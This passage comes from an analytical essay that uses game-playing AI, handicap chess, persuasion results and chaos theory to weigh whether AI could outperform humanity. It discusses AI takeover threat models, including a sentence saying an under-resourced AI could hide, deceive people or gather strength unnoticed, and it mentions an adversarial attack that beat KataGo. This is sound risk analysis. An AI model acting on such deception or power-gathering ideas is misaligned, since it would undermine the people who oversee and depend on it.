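*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two counterexamples. Human efforts to predict protein structures had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for years to prove. These are real gains outside games, and the theorem-proving example has become much stronger in 2026. But people can check the answers in both tasks, so they resemble chess more than most work does.

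Persuasion is a better test because it has no right answer. According to the reply, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion are already proving wrong. AI later beat champion debaters by a clear margin, but its lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. The debaters were therefore well below the best possible result for a ten-turn conversation, but perhaps not far below the best possible argument in 55 words.

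### What made the games favourable

The third premise is the weakest, because games are unusually well suited to training a machine. The rules are exact, so a developer can write a perfect simulator. Running it takes little compute, so a program can practise almost without limit. Every game also ends with a clear result, which the program can learn from. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games of Stratego, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

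| Activity | Exact rules | Simulator | Clear result | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Perfect | After every game | Millions of games |
| Table tennis | Yes | Good but imperfect | After every point | Mostly simulated |
| Mathematical proof | Yes | None needed | When Lean accepts the proof | Many attempts |
| Testing a new drug | No | Poor | After years | Few trials |
| Running a company | No | Poor | Late and open to dispute | Few attempts |

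Genewein and colleagues think that wherever a good simulator exists, developers can produce more training data by using more computing power. They are less confident about what they call the evaluation problem. To train a general system beyond human level, developers need feedback that covers all kinds of work and stays reliable when the system is better than the people judging it. The rules of Go provide this feedback, but nobody has an equivalent for running a company.

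Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Models trained mainly on human writing may be good at combining human concepts but unable to form new ones. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AlphaGo Zero did develop its own ideas about Go without any human games, so machines can go beyond human ideas in some settings. But it started with the rules of Go, which define the stones and what counts as winning. A scientist has to work out what is worth measuring, then test new ideas against the world.

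The argument from games is strong for activities with a good simulator or a reliable checker, and the recent results in mathematics fit that pattern. Elsewhere, it is a reason to expect that better performance is possible, but not that today's methods will achieve it.

### Predicting who will win without predicting how

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has pointed out that we can predict a stronger player's victory without predicting its moves. Someone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat an amateur. The Elo formula also predicts results this way, using only the two players' ratings. When asked to explain how an AI would defeat humanity, people who worry about advanced AI reply that an amateur should expect to lose to Stockfish even without knowing how it will win.

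The prediction is reliable only if the task leaves room for skill, because even a perfect player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. The player's strength must also extend to the position at hand. Judging by its rating, KataGo should have easily beaten the researcher who defeated it with the cyclic attack.

To predict the outcome, we also have to know the player's goal. In chess the rules define it, but a general system's goals may differ from those its developers intended. If we didn't know its goals, we could predict that the system would probably achieve them, but not what would happen.

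Ratings also come from past results. Stockfish's strength has been measured over a vast number of games, but nobody has a similar record for a general system in conflict with people. Yudkowsky's point shows that such a system could win by means nobody foresees, but whether it would win depends on how large its advantage is and how much that advantage matters in the conflict.

### Intelligence against resources

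A new AI system would probably start with far fewer resources than humanity has, so some writers have used handicap chess to examine how far intelligence can make up for that disadvantage. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes beating Stockfish when it started without its queen. He was responding to the claim that a superintelligent AI would find a plan good enough to overcome any shortage of resources. By the same reasoning, he argued, Stockfish should obviously have beaten him.

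Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish was a poor choice for the test because human experts play much better from behind. Hikaru Nakamura reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately losing his queen in every game, and another grandmaster, Aman Hambleton, reached 2100 while giving up his queen for a pawn within the first four turns. Stockfish would easily beat either of them in an ordinary game, so winning from behind against a weaker player is partly a separate skill. Leela's odds bots have that skill and have since beaten players far stronger than titotal.

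KataGo learned some of this skill by playing against copies of itself that searched as little as an eighth as much. In the same discussion, its main developer explained that this teaches it more than a set of traps, because both sides use the same network and the weaker side soon learns to avoid any trap that works too well. A general strategy for exploiting the extra search remains useful.

People have also misjudged how large a handicap skill can overcome. Larry Kaufman recalled in 2025 that a decade earlier, in slow chess, the best engine could barely afford to start without a knight against players rated about 2100. With Leela Chess Zero, the break-even point is now about 2600. "We keep blowing by what we thought those limits were", he wrote.

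Strong players can still beat Leela when it gives up enough material, so handicap chess is evidence against the claim that intelligence can overcome any disadvantage. It is also a reason to be less confident that a particular disadvantage will be enough for the human to win, since titotal's result at queen odds held for Stockfish but not for a program designed to play at those odds.

None of this shows how large a disadvantage in resources greater intelligence could overcome in a real conflict. An AI with few resources could hide, bargain, deceive people or gather strength before anyone noticed, whereas a chess program has to play the position it is given. The AI could also act many times while its opponents were still deciding what to do. But humanity's lead in resources could be much larger than an extra queen in chess, and people can change the rules.

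The commenters argued about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes. One thought spreading enough forged money could have wrecked the British economy. Another replied that the government could have restored people's balances from tax and bank records and issued notes that were harder to forge. A losing chess player can't similarly restore an earlier position or change the rules.

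### Chaos and missing information

Some limits apply to any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error that started out the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

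Heninger and Johnson apply this reasoning to the weather and the human brain. Weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than historical averages. If some human behaviour is chaotic, even a superintelligence couldn't predict it exactly, which would make precise long-term control of a person harder. But persuasion doesn't require exact predictions. The AI that beat the debaters changed people's opinions on average without simulating anyone's brain.

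*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if the world were too chaotic for planning to work, people couldn't plan either, yet they do. Chaos theory doesn't establish how much predictable structure people have missed, which is the real question. The essay adds that a system too chaotic to predict may still be controllable. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* agrees that control is possible but says it requires continual intervention. An AI could therefore steer a chaotic process that it could keep monitoring and adjusting, but it couldn't set off a long chain of events and rely on the result.

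Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a similar idea to argue that advanced AI might have little advantage in long-term strategy. Their evidence, as AI Impacts describes it, is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, so people with narrow AI tools might keep up with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds that unlikely because extra intelligence still helps in an unpredictable setting, though it may help less, and leaders may simply need other qualities such as charisma.

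Garry Kasparov began promoting chess teams of a person and a computer in 1998, and argued for years that they could beat the best computer alone. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

Missing information sets another limit. Ataraxos guesses hidden pieces well but can't see them, and no poker player can know the next card. In medicine, the missing facts may not exist until someone runs a trial. Forecasting world events combines missing information with chaos, so it is a useful test of how far AI can surpass people. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites findings from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. If models overtake those forecasters and then stop improving, there is probably little left to gain. If their lead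 keeps growing, that would suggest people had missed a great deal that could be predicted.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of these arguments assume that a system can have more or less intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this. They argue that superintelligence, as usually described, isn't a coherent idea, and that what matters is the power people gain from technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence can be ranked even though it has many dimensions. For example, a person is more intelligent than a mouse.

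That reply works for comparing people with mice, because people do better on nearly all the tasks we would count. It works less well for current AI, which may beat every human at one task and do badly at a related one. Whether such a system is more intelligent than a person depends on how much weight each task gets.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which fixes the weight given to each task. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle run, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can calculate the score exactly, and a system could score well while doing badly at things people care about. Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to what "more intelligent" could mean rather than as a test, and they expect real systems to be uneven.

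If they are right, a general system will probably not overtake people in everything at once. The games suggest that the order will depend more on whether the system can easily practise a task and find out whether it succeeded than on how hard the task seems to people.
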